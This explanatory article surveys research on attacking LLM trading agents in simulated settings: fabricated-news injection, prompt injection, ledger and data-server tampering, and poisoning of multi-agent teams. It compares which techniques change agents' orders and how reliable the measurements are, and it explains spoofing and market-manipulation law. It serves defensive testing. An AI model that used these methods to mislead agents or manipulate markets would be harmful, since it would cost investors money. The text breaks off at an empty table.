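# Testing autonomous trading agents for vulnerabilities without putting them in live markets

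## Trading agents, market manipulation and the reasons to test outside live markets

A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades by itself. Programs have traded on exchanges for decades, mostly by following fixed rules or statistical models. In newer agents, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads prices and news and decides what to trade. The main attraction of such an agent is that it can act on text no programmer anticipated, but this also makes it vulnerable, because anyone who can get text to it may be able to influence what it buys and sells.

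Researchers mostly look for these weaknesses away from real exchanges. They ask an agent for a single decision based on doctored news, feed it past prices day by day, put it in an artificial market with other simulated traders, or let it trade on a private copy of a blockchain. Each setting lacks something a live market has, and much of the subject therefore concerns how far test results apply to live trading.

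### One order from start to finish

Most designs repeat the same cycle. The agent gathers prices and news, looks up its holdings and its notes on earlier decisions, reasons about what to do, sends an order and records the result. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the decision as a function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here m is the day's market snapshot: the opening, high, low and closing prices, the volume, and indicators computed from past prices. The text, x, holds news, social media posts, company fundamentals and sometimes analyst commentary. The action is buy, sell or hold, and the quantity is a whole number of shares. A take-profit order closes the position once it has gained a set amount, and a stop-loss order sells once the price falls to a set level. The paper's own test agent does all this in one call to the model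 GPT-4o-mini, with 130 lines of code around it. Larger designs divide the work among several LLM agents in the roles of analyst, researcher, manager and trader.

Suppose an agent holds 400 shares of a company at about $50 each and is instructed to follow trends and react to news. In the morning it fetches the price and a batch of headlines. Someone has posted an invented report that the chief executive has been arrested, and the agent's news feed has picked it up, so it reaches the agent looking like any other item. Wang and Saxena call this information injection, and they assume the attacker can only post in public. If the agent sells, it breaks none of its rules, because it is instructed to treat news as evidence.

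In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker plants text that contains new instructions for the agent, such as to ignore its strategy and buy a particular stock. The text can arrive in the same news feed or in the reply from any outside tool the agent calls while it reasons.

The agent then checks its records. If an intruder has altered the ledger to show no shares, the agent may buy another 400 and end up with twice the risk its owner wanted, even though every headline it read was true. Wang and Saxena describe TradeTrap as a benchmark that disturbs the ledger and three other components: the intake of market information, the strategy and the execution of orders. To do this, an attacker needs access to the operator's system, which is much harder to get than a social media account.

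The agent then decides to sell and sends the order to the broker. A fault at this step can change the size or direction of the trade after the agent has finished reasoning. Finally, the agent records the trade and its reasons in memory. If the report of the arrest was a hoax, the note about it may still be there the next morning, after newspapers have corrected the story.

### What an order does to the price

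An exchange keeps an order book, the list of unfilled orders to buy and sell. Suppose the book for this company holds bids for 100 shares at $50.00, 300 at $49.95 and 1,000 at $49.80. The agent sells its 400 shares at whatever price it can get. The first 100 go at $50.00 and the other 300 at $49.95, an average of about $49.96, and the best remaining bid is $49.80. The change in price that an order causes is called its price impact. It is small here, but a second agent that sells 400 shares a moment later gets only $49.80 for each, and a fourth would exhaust the book and push the price even lower.

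Spoofing exploits the same list. A trader who wants to sell at a high price places large buy orders that she intends to cancel. Other traders, or their software, treat these orders as strong demand and raise their bids. She sells to them and cancels the buy orders.

The test results repeatedly use two measures of performance, drawdown and the Sharpe ratio. Drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low, so an account that falls from a peak of $22,000 to $16,500 has had a drawdown of 25%. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what short-term government debt pays) divided by the volatility of returns. An agent that earns 10% a year when the risk-free rate is 4%, with a volatility of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Testers want both figures because an attack can barely reduce the final profit yet cause a loss along the way that the account's owner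 would never have accepted.

### Deception, manipulation and crowding

Tests look for three failures that need quite different set-ups.

An agent can be tricked into trading on false information, which loses its owner money and benefits whoever took the opposite position beforehand. Such hoaxes predate LLMs. In 2000, a fake press release cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. To test an agent for this weakness, testers need only show it the false item and see whether its decision changes.

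An agent can also manipulate the market, for example by spoofing, spreading false claims about a stock it holds, or settling into keeping prices high alongside a rival agent. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) review 15 academic designs under a framework they call FARSIGHT. They treat manipulation mainly as a consequence of an earlier attack, in which an outsider compromises the agent and then uses it against the market. An agent told to maximise profit could also start manipulating the market without an outsider's involvement. A recording of past prices can't test for either case because it has no other traders for the agent to mislead and no price that moves when they react.

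The remaining failure requires no attacker. Agents that run on the same few models and read the same feeds may all sell at the same moment, each for a defensible reason. When Wang and Saxena put 400 agents that sell on falling prices into a simulated market, a crash of 9.2% deepened to 17.3%. Testing one agent alone cannot reveal this problem. According to the same review, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and in June Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by trading agents.

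### Agents at retail brokers

Until 2026 most of this concerned research prototypes and professional firms. In late May the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems call other companies' software. The Information reported more than 70,000 agentic accounts in early July. Robinhood (2026) said that over 150,000 customers had opened one by 29 September, the day it also announced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the built-in agents, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

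Other brokers offer the connection. Wang and Saxena say Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed Robinhood, and Roberts lists Public, eToro and Coinbase.

Agentic accounts still hold modest amounts. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that customers held more than $250 million in them, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 per account on the September count. For October, Robinhood (2026) reported $383 billion in total customer assets and $14.8 billion in shares traded on an average day. If every agentic account had sold everything at once, the sales would have been under 2% of one day's share trading by Robinhood's own customers. Sales of that size seem unlikely to crash a large stock, but they could affect a thinly traded small company, and Wang and Saxena expect compromised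 retail agents to do damage in low-liquidity stocks.

Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same figure as tool queries. The second reading is far more plausible, because 30 million a day is about 200 per account. That would be far too many trades for accounts of this size, but it is a reasonable number of queries if each price or balance check counts.

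According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent that a customer connects can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and order history, but can place orders only in a dedicated account. A successful prompt injection could therefore lose only the money in that account, though it might leak information about the others. Customers can also cap how much the agent trades at a time. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists approval of each trade as on by default for the agents in the company's app, but a customer who connects an outside agent can tell it to trade without asking.

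When Robinhood launched agentic trading in May, customers could disconnect their agent by tapping a button and would be notified of every trade, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card*. But Robinhood warns in its overview that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The button is a kill switch, a control outside the agent's model that stops its trading at once, but it works only if a person is awake and watching. Robinhood makes the customer responsible for whatever the agent does, and Roberts considers it unclear where legal liability would fall.

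The academic designs that hobbyists copy have fewer controls than this. None of the 15 papers that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to answer, and none of the seven code releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. The releases also contain no code for sending real orders, so anyone who connects one to a broker has to write that code and should build the limits with it. Wang and Saxena's ratings involve judgement, and an LLM-based assessment that repeated their work disagreed with them on 53% of the individual judgements.

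### Why researchers stay off live markets

The simplest reason to test outside live markets is that trading losses usually can't be reversed. Exchanges can cancel some clearly erroneous trades, but only within narrow limits, and if an agent sells at a bad price after a fake headline, the sale is normally valid.

A test in a live market also affects traders who never agreed to take part, such as a pension fund that buys from a malfunctioning agent or a private investor who sells because the test has pushed the price down. A false news item posted in public reaches people as well as the agent under test.

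Market-manipulation law applies to experiments too. In the European Union, Article 15 of the Market Abuse Regulation prohibits market manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12 defines manipulation to include placing orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and spreading information that a person knew or should have known to be false. Because the test for orders is their actual or likely effect, a researcher could not defend misleading orders merely by having meant no harm. Article 12 makes an exception for orders placed for legitimate reasons and in line with a market practice that the regulator accepts, but deceiving other traders to see how they respond is unlikely to qualify.

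American law depends more on state of mind. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of transactions that moves a security's price, or creates the appearance of active trading, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, issued under the same Act, prohibits fraud and materially false statements in connection with a purchase or sale of securities. For futures and other derivatives, section 4c(a)(5) of the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits spoofing by name and defines it by the intention to cancel a bid or offer before it trades. These intent requirements give little protection to an experimenter who places spoof orders to test whether agents fall for them, because the experimenter intends from the start to cancel the orders and none of the provisions contains an exception for research. How the provisions apply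 to an agent that starts spoofing without being told to is much less settled.

Some live tests probably avoid all this. A researcher could show a false headline privately to her own agent, let it place a small genuine order and bear the loss herself. A few researchers have gone further and run manipulation experiments in live markets. But even in the private test, the researcher could not rerun the same day without the attack. Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful when the agent's decision with the planted text differs from its decision on the same inputs without it. Outside a live market, that comparison takes two runs. On a live exchange, the researcher could run a second, unattacked agent alongside the first to learn how the decision changed, but she still would not know what the price would have done if the first agent had never sold.

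EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms before using them, so off-market testing is partly a legal duty. The main test environments differ as follows, ordered from the most controlled to the live market.

| Environment | What happens in it | Real prices? | Do prices react to the agent's orders? | Real money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-decision test | The agent makes one decision on a fixed set of prices and news | Usually, from the past | No | No |
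| Historical replay | The agent receives past prices and news in order | Yes, from the past | No | No |
| Simulated market | The agent trades with other simulated traders | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Copied blockchain | The agent trades on a private copy of a blockchain and its exchanges | Yes, up to the moment of copying | Yes, by the copied exchanges' pricing rules | No |
| Paper trading | The agent trades pretend money at current prices | Yes, live | No | No |
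| Real-money contest or live experiment | The agent sends orders to a real market | Yes, live | Yes | Yes |

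## Tests of single decisions with fabricated news

In the simplest test, the tester gives an agent one stock's prices, indicators and news for a single day, once with a false news item and once without, then compares the agent's two orders.

Wang and Saxena built *Fake News, Real Crashes* around this comparison. They calculate an attack success rate (ASR) for each false item A, stock t and trading mode μ, which sets how readily the agent trades:

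ASR(A, t, μ) = (1/R) Σᵣ 1[π⁽ʳ⁾(m, x ⊕ A) ≠ π⁽⁰⁾(m, x)]

Here m and x are the market snapshot and the text, as before, and x ⊕ A is the text with the false item added. The reference decision π⁽⁰⁾ comes from a run without the false item at temperature 0, which makes the model's output as repeatable as possible. The R attacked runs use temperature 0.1, which adds a little randomness. The bracket equals 1 when an attacked decision differs from the reference and 0 when it doesn't, so if seven of ten attacked runs differ, the rate is 70%. Decisions differ only if the action or the number of shares changes, so a new stop-loss level on the same order doesn't count.

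Any change in the agent's decision counts as a successful attack, because an attacker who expects the agent to react can take a position beforehand. In the tests built on types of event, 474 of 543 changed decisions (87%) moved in the direction the false news was meant to cause. In 60 of the other 69, the agent cancelled a planned purchase on bad news but didn't sell.

### Which false items worked

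Wang and Saxena wrote 62 short fake news items. Twenty-five of them use five techniques: inventing a hard fact, asserting a change of mood, presenting selected evidence, faking a panel of technical indicators, and presenting several sources as if they agreed independently. The other 37 imitate seven types of event, such as takeovers, regulatory action and earnings surprises. The main tests used all 25 technique items and 22 of the event items on 15 US stocks, and the whole study included about 10,000 decisions. Wang and Saxena didn't combine every event with every technique, although they describe the benchmark as crossing the two, so it is hard to tell whether the technique or the type of event matters more.

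Fabricated news changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, and prompt injection did so in 14% of 3,000. A quarter of the prompt injections targeted the agent's tools, but this agent had none, and excluding those injections raises the figure to 16%. The injections were also simple, well-known ones that had not been tuned to this agent, so the result is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with injected instructions. Some of the "selected evidence" items specify what the agent should base its decision on, which comes close to an instruction.

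Invented facts were the most effective technique, at 79%, and claims about mood were the least effective, at 51%. Two invented facts about company executives changed the order on all 15 stocks in every run. Among types of event, regulatory news had the highest rate, at 67%, and vague market narratives had the lowest, at 26%, though individual regulatory items ranged from 29% to 87%.

When Wang and Saxena removed surface signs of credibility from one of the two strongest items, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. This test covered only one stock, with five runs per wording. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not weaken the strongest item. The agent did check which company a story was about, since an item that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

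### What the agent was about to do

The agent's existing plan made a large difference to whether an attack succeeded. The fake indicator panel succeeded 91% of the time when the agent had planned no trade, and 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that a fake panel can supply a reason to trade where there was none, but can't outweigh real indicators that already support a purchase. Invented facts succeeded 69% of the time when no trade was planned and 100% when the agent was about to buy. However, the agent planned to buy the same five stocks throughout and planned no trade in the other ten, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the companies. Success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, and the agent had planned no trade in either.

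Counting changed orders as successes also produces some odd results. When the agent already owned the stock, no attack counted as a success, but only because the agent was going to sell anyway and its order stayed the same. The two executive stories, both bad news, changed the order on all ten stocks where the agent held nothing and planned no trade, presumably to a sale. The agent's instructions describe selling only as a way to reduce or close a position. A broker might reject that order or treat it as a short sale, a bet that the price will fall, but the attack success rate is the same either way.

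### Results by model and by team

Wang and Saxena replayed their strongest false news items on other models. In most of their tests, each item came at the end of the news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. In the "blended" runs, it appeared at the top as an ordinary headline.

| Model | Five strongest technique items, labelled | Twelve strongest event items, labelled | The same twelve, blended |
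|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0% | 46% |

GPT-4o ignored fake indicators and fake agreement between sources, both of which it could check against the real data it had, but invented facts succeeded 93% of the time. Invented facts succeeded less often against GPT-5 (43%), but fake indicators succeeded more often (60%).

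The jump from 0% to 46% is a reason for test designers to be wary of labeling a false story as an attack. Real attackers don't add such labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune when the label was present. But the jump appeared only in this model, and Wang and Saxena moved the item at the same time as they removed the label, so either change could be responsible.

They also tested teams of LLM agents in which the same trader always made the final decision. The success rate fell from 75% for a single agent to 9% in a star arrangement, where three analysts report to an aggregator that briefs the trader. It was 28% for a chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader, and 74% when three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader acted. These figures cover eight stocks and count only changes of action, so they aren't comparable with the 62% above. The false story appeared in some intermediate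 agent's output in every run, even in the star arrangement, where it rarely changed the trader's action.

### Would true news have done the same?

An agent that trades on news should change its order when an important true report arrives, so a changed order doesn't show that the agent is gullible. Suppose a tester gives four agents 100 false reports and 100 true reports of similar importance, and reruns 100 decisions without adding a report. The hypothetical results below show how many decisions change.

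| Agent | After a false report | After a true report | On a rerun with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 65 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 65 | 0 |
| D | 62 | 64 | 55 |

Agent B has the lowest attack success rate, but only because it ignores the news. Agent A reacts to news but can't tell true reports from false ones. Agent D changes its decisions more or less at random, so most of the 62 "successes" recorded against it were not caused by the attack. Only agent C distinguishes between true and false reports, and its attack success rate is more than three times that of B.

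Wang and Saxena ran the rerun check on their main agent, repeating each stock's clean decision ten times at the attack temperature. None of the 150 decisions changed, which rules out agent D. They didn't test genuine breaking news, so their agent could resemble A or C, and the star team, with its 9%, could resemble B. They list a false-positive rate of about 0% for the star, where a false positive is a harmless run that a defence disrupts, but they measured it on runs with no breaking news. Without an attack, the star placed an order on only one of the eight stocks, as did the single agent. Wang and Saxena propose judging future defences by attack success at a fixed false-positive rate on real news.

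The rerun check also covers only GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's temperature is fixed, and Wang and Saxena used the majority result from three clean runs as its reference, so an unknown part of its 45% may be noise.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) compared how fabricated and genuine articles affect forecasts of stock returns, which an investor might trade on. They used newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They placed a fabricated article at the top of five news passages and counted how often it changed the model's call of up, down or too small to act on. The fabricated article changed 64% of calls, while a genuine article from the same fortnight, in the same position, changed 22%.

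This shows that the effect doesn't come merely from adding another document. It doesn't show that false reports sway models more than true ones, because Zhang and Stadie had each fabricated article written to push a particular forecast, while the genuine articles were recent news the system hadn't retrieved. A fair comparison would need true reports as dramatic and relevant as the false ones, and these are rare.

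Zhang and Stadie also asked the models whether each passage was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones as fabricated. When they used these judgements as a filter, it removed nearly every fabricated article but also 34% of the genuine passages. If 100 out of 10,000 passages were false, a filter like that would discard about 3,400 true passages to catch the false ones.

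These controls are needed because average accuracy can hide an attack. The forecasts got the direction right 52% of the time with the fabricated article and 48% without it. But when the article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The two effects largely cancelled out in the average because the articles were right about half the time.

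Reacting to true news may do little to improve an agent's trading. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, yet they did no worse when the researchers removed the news or replaced it with another company's headlines. A control test with genuine news can therefore show that an agent responds to events, but not that it responds well.

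### Pricing agents and repeated false reports

One way round the problem is to build a market in which the correct response is known. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, had LLM agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Demand in this market never changes, so a gloomy comment about demand contains no information and a good agent should ignore it. They measured the effect with an index of the firms' average profit:

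Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An attack succeeds if it moves Δ by more than 0.5. With GPT-4o, one gloomy sentence moved Δ from 0.61 to −1.88, well below the competitive level. Changing only the order in which prices appeared moved it by 0.67. In all three models that Lee and Park checked, neutral sentences in the same place had much smaller effects than the gloomy one, which suggests the models were reacting to the sentence's meaning.

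Their threshold is less reliable. With no attack, Llama-8B averaged −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in the control experiment, although both used two firms, 300 rounds and the same five random seeds. That difference is about four times the threshold for a "successful" attack. The gloomy sentence still had a clear effect, because it pushed the index below −3 both times, but smaller effects in this model could easily be noise.

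In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how the number of false reports affects forecasts, using 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and three forecasting systems built on small open models. In one system, a single false article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, five moved 74% and ten moved 89%. But five balanced articles on the same topic, used as a control, moved 30% of forecasts in the same direction, so the false content accounts for roughly 44 percentage points of the 74.

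Lu and Zhang also found that it made no difference whether an article was attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website. This seems to contradict Wang and Saxena, who suggest that trading agents weigh attribution more heavily than forecasters do. But the two studies used different models, and Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's label, while Wang and Saxena edited the text of the claim. Neither study settles how much a story's source matters.

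Zhang and Stadie found that contradictory reports made forecasts less cautious when they supplied two fabricated articles that argued for opposite directions. The share of forecasts on these questions that were too small to act on fell from 68% without the articles to 31% with both. The written explanations usually mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction.

The three studies of false news report success rates that look alike but measure different things:

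| Study | What counts as success | Success rate | Changes on clean reruns | Changes with genuine or neutral articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | The order differs in action or quantity | 62% | 0% | Not tested |
| Zhang and Stadie | A forecast that opposed the false article moves to its side | 82% | 17% | 22% of calls, against 64% for the fabricated article |
| Lu and Zhang, five articles | A forecast crosses 50% to the attacker's side | 74% | 12% | 30% |

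Other papers use the term "attack success rate" even more loosely. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues use it for the drop in a financial agent's accuracy, so an agent that falls from 89% to 36% has a rate of 53%.

### What one decision can and can't show

Single-decision tests are cheap. Wang and Saxena put the cost of one GPT-4o-mini decision at about $0.0005, so 10,000 would cost around $5. At that price, a tester can repeat every case, change one detail at a time and attribute any difference to that detail. However, repeating cases doesn't make them more varied. The 3,750 main runs come from 15 stocks on a single day, and another day could produce different plans and rates.

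The tester also hands the false item to the agent, which a real attacker can't do. When Zhang and Stadie left the article in a news archive for the systems to find, most simple search methods retrieved it in 2–4% of runs, and the best did so in 15%. Their reconstructions of two deployed forecasting systems, which search many times for each question, found it in about 90% of runs. The danger to a trading agent therefore depends on how it gathers news as well as how it reacts.

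A changed order also doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. Wang and Saxena gave an agent $10,000 and let it trade for two months after a single false item, which changed its final balance by $125 or less on average. Repeated attacks could do more damage, since each bad trade changes the cash and shares the agent brings to the next decision. In a live market, a convincing hoax would move the price within minutes and the company might soon deny it, so the agent would see the story alongside a falling price or a correction. Wang and Saxena's agent saw neither, and they leave to future work the effect of genuine reports that contradict the false one.

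## Replays of past prices with faults and attacks added

A single-decision test ends once the agent has chosen an order. A historical replay carries the consequences into the following days, so an agent that sold on a false report yesterday starts this morning with more cash and fewer shares. Testers usually go through these steps:

1. They fix the period, the assets the agent may trade and its starting capital.
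2. They feed the agent each day's prices and news in order, fill its orders at the recorded prices and update its account.
3. They do this once with nothing altered, which gives them a clean run.
4. They return to the first day and the same starting capital, and run the agent again with one component altered, such as the news feed or the record of its holdings.
5. They compare the decisions in the two runs, and then the two accounts.

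Once the attacked agent and the clean agent make different decisions, their later decisions are harder to compare. Suppose a false report on Monday makes the attacked agent sell its 40 shares. On Tuesday prices fall and the clean agent sells its 40 shares, but the attacked agent has none left to sell. Their decisions differ on both days, although the attack happened only on Monday. To isolate the effect of Monday's report, a tester has to reset the accounts each morning or stop counting differences after the first one. To measure the total damage, the tester should compare the accounts instead of the decisions.

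### A month of share prices with one component altered

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) altered an agent's news, tools, instructions and records in turn. They replayed prices from 1 to 31 October 2025 for about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and gave each agent $5,000. The replay left out trading fees and slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price she gets.

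They tested two designs. The tool-choosing agent decides for itself which tools to call and when, as in the open-source project AI-Trader. The fixed-pipeline agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order, as in another open-source project, ValueCell. Yan and colleagues divide both designs into four components:

- Market information. They planted false stories in the news and social media feeds. In a separate attack, they put a counterfeit data server between the agent and its price and news tools. The server behaved normally until a set date and then returned invented data.
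- Strategy. They rewrote the agent's own instructions so that the cues about when to buy and sell pointed the wrong way. They call this prompt injection, but it requires access to the operator's system, which someone who plants text in a news feed doesn't have.
- Portfolio and ledger. They added invented trades to the file where the agent looks up its holdings. In another attack, they misreported one holding every time the agent asked, while they kept the correct figure elsewhere.
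- Execution. They list delays and misuse of the order tools as threats, but they report no experiment on either.

Each experiment altered one thing and left the rest as in the clean run. The results below are all percentages.

| Agent and condition | Return over the month | Largest drawdown | Most held in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-choosing, clean, no news | 7.81 | 2.33 | 39 |
| Tool-choosing, real news added | 11.59 | 4.67 | 80 |
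| Tool-choosing, false news added | 5.26 | 4.92 | 77 |
| Tool-choosing, rewritten instructions | 0.89 | 8.12 | 100 |
| Tool-choosing, invented trades in its records | 1.88 | 3.41 | 43 |
| Tool-choosing, one holding reported as zero | 9.83 | 3.12 | 63 |
| Fixed-pipeline, clean | 0.91 or 0.99 | 1.59 or 1.53 | 19 or 16 |
| Fixed-pipeline, false news added | 5.83 | 0.99 | 19 |
| Fixed-pipeline, rewritten instructions | 0.57 | 1.83 | 16 |
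| Fixed-pipeline, invented trades in its records | −0.17 | 1.74 | 15 |
| Fixed-pipeline, one holding overstated | −61.02 | 91.97 | 100 |

The misreported holdings had opposite effects on the two agents. The tool-choosing agent saw its holdings of the target stock reported as zero at every decision, so it kept buying and unknowingly put up to 63% of its money in that one company. The stock did well, and the agent finished with a higher return than in the clean run. Anyone who judged the test by the final return would count this fault as an improvement.

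The fixed-pipeline agent saw a holding that never shrank, so it kept selling. The replay allowed short sales, and the agent built up a growing short position in a rising market. Its exposure averaged almost 6.5 times the value of its account. A real broker demands collateral for short positions and would probably have closed this one much earlier, so the 61% loss is a poor forecast of what an owner would lose. But the loss does show that nothing in the agent compared its orders with the holding it saw. A program that checks the broker's records before each order would catch this fault without a language model.

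That run also has a positive Sharpe ratio of 1.98, because the ratio uses the plain average of daily returns. A fall of 50% followed by a rise of 60% averages +5% a day but leaves the account down 20%.

Yan and colleagues publish a three-day log of the test with the counterfeit data server. On 22 October the server reported that Microsoft had fallen by 61% to $200 and Apple by 60% to $100. The agent treated these prices as bargains and spent $1,900 of its $2,639 in cash on the two stocks. The next day the server reported prices near their old levels, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent claimed it still held nine Apple shares and did nothing. Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination, but their summary of that day's input mentions a reconciliation in which part of the holding remained, so the agent may have relied on a false record.

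In the log, the purchases go through at the invented prices. A real broker would have filled them at the market price, above $500 a share for Microsoft, and the agent's cash wouldn't have covered both orders. The agent could then have detected the problem.

The fixed-pipeline agent's result with false news is hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.83% return as close to the clean baseline and conclude that a fixed pipeline partly absorbs false information. But the clean return in their other tables is 0.91% or 0.99%, so the agent made about six times as much with false news as without it. They also didn't test this agent with real news added, which would have shown whether extra text changes its trading even when the text is true.

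### How much of the difference is chance

The difference between real and false news looks clearer for the tool-choosing agent, whose return fell from 11.59% with real news to 5.26% with false news. However, Yan and colleagues report only one figure for each condition and no spread between repeated runs.

The volatility they report gives a sense of how much an account like this moves by chance. It was 30.19% for the run with real news. Their formula for volatility leaves out the scaling from days to years, but a daily figure of 30% would be impossible alongside a drawdown below 5%, so the number must be annual. If returns in different months are independent, their variances add up, and the monthly standard deviation is the annual one divided by the square root of 12:

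30.19% / √12 ≈ 8.7 percentage points

The gap between the runs is smaller than one standard deviation of the monthly return.

This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because both runs used the same prices. If the whole market rose by 5% in October, both accounts gained from it, and that luck largely cancels out in the comparison. The false-news run had an annual volatility of 18.49%, or about 5.3 points a month. If ρ is the correlation between the two accounts' returns, the standard deviation of the monthly difference is:

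√(8.7² + 5.3² − 2ρ × 8.7 × 5.3)

The standard deviation of the gap between the accounts' returns is 10.2 points if the accounts moved independently and 5.5 points if their correlation was 0.8. Even with perfect correlation it would be 3.4 points, and the observed gap would be less than twice that. False news may well reduce this agent's return, but one month of results can't establish that it does.

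Using the same prices in both runs also can't remove the luck of individual trades. At one point the agent with real news had 80% of its money in a single stock. An 8% move in that stock would change the account's value by 6.4%, which is as large as the gap between the two runs, so one lucky purchase could explain the whole difference.

Testers need to replay the same month more than once to measure how much the results vary because the model answers differently each time. They also need to replay other months to see whether the effect of a fault or attack depends on which way prices moved.

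Yan and colleagues' tables suggest that reruns matter. The clean fixed-pipeline agent has a volatility of 9.29% in two tables and 5.70% in another, with slightly different returns, as if they had run it twice. One of its Sharpe ratios also looks wrong. They report that rewritten instructions cut the ratio from 2.89 to 1.22, but the clean agent's annual return of 11.61% divided by its volatility of 9.29% is about 1.2, which would mean almost no fall.

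With rewritten instructions, the tool-choosing agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had nearly all its money in one stock. This change in behaviour is much better evidence of a successful attack than the fall in the agent's return, which could depend on luck in the month tested. The return also excludes trading costs, which would have been higher for a real owner with 391 trades.

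### Sixty days of false Bitcoin news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the attacker by making small changes to real news items, such as altering a figure, a date or a stated cause. The system discards versions that stray too far from the original or that a detector would probably flag, and adds the rest to the archive that the trading agent searches. After each round, it makes more use of the kinds of change that altered the agent's decisions. The test replayed Bitcoin trading from 1 March to 29 April 2023, with new false items every day. Most current models' training data covers that period.

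Liu and colleagues measure exposure (the share of retrieved items that were false) and attack success (the share of decisions that differed from the clean run). They compare their system with three general methods for producing misleading text.

| Attack | Agent's return | Attack success | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTrader | +22.27% | 26.67% | 69.00% |
| AutoRedTeamer | +44.18% | 21.67% | 43.67% |
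| Pliny | +52.73% | 16.67% | 35.00% |
| LIFE | +39.86% | 15.00% | 73.00% |
| No attack | +23.50% | – | – |

With one decision a day, 26.67% is 16 days out of 60 and the next best method's 21.67% is 13, a lead of three days. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Each removal lowered the number of successful days by two to five, which they take as confirmation that every part contributes. They don't report how many decisions change when the clean agent is run again. If two or three do, most of these comparisons are weak evidence.

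LIFE's false items made up more of what the agent read than AutoRedTrader's did, yet they changed only nine decisions. This fits the large differences between techniques in the single-decision tests. A tester who counts only how often false items reach the agent would therefore rank the attacks wrongly.

The returns are even less informative. Liu and colleagues' attack lowered the agent's return from 23.50% to 22.27%, which they treat as supporting evidence of harm, while all three rival attacks raised it by 16 to 29 points. Bitcoin rose by roughly a quarter over these two months, so an attack that kept the agent invested longer could easily make it money. An owner whose agent earned 52.73% under attack would probably not suspect a problem.

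Besides publishing news, AutoRedTrader's attacker can rewrite the agent's own prompt to encourage a known investor bias, such as overconfidence after a run of gains. Without the prompt rewriting, the success rate was 23.33% (14 days), which is the fairer figure for an attacker who can only place false text in the archive.

Liu and colleagues tried a defence that gives the agent a summary of recent price movements and of what followed similar movements in the past. With it, attacks succeeded on 11 days instead of 16. Exposure also fell, from 69% to 42%, so the summary may have helped mainly by changing which items the agent retrieved.

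### Where an attack enters a team of agents

In a team of agents, the effect of a false item depends on which agent reads it and which makes the final decision. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a team of analysts, researchers, traders and a risk manager over 61 trading days in the first quarter of 2026. The team traded Bitcoin and four large technology stocks, making one decision per asset per day, or 305 in total. The test period falls after the models' training data ends, so that data couldn't have included the prices.

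Na and colleagues define success more narrowly than Liu and colleagues. The attacker has a target, buy or sell, and only days on which the clean team chose something else count:

ASR = (days on which the attack moves the decision to the target) / (days on which the clean decision was not the target)

They paired each role with one attack. To estimate what a changed decision costs, they took the sequence of decisions made without attacks, replaced a single day's decision with the one made under attack, and recalculated the final value of a $100,000 account.

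| Attack | Role attacked | Success, target sell | Success, target buy | Mean change in final value per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
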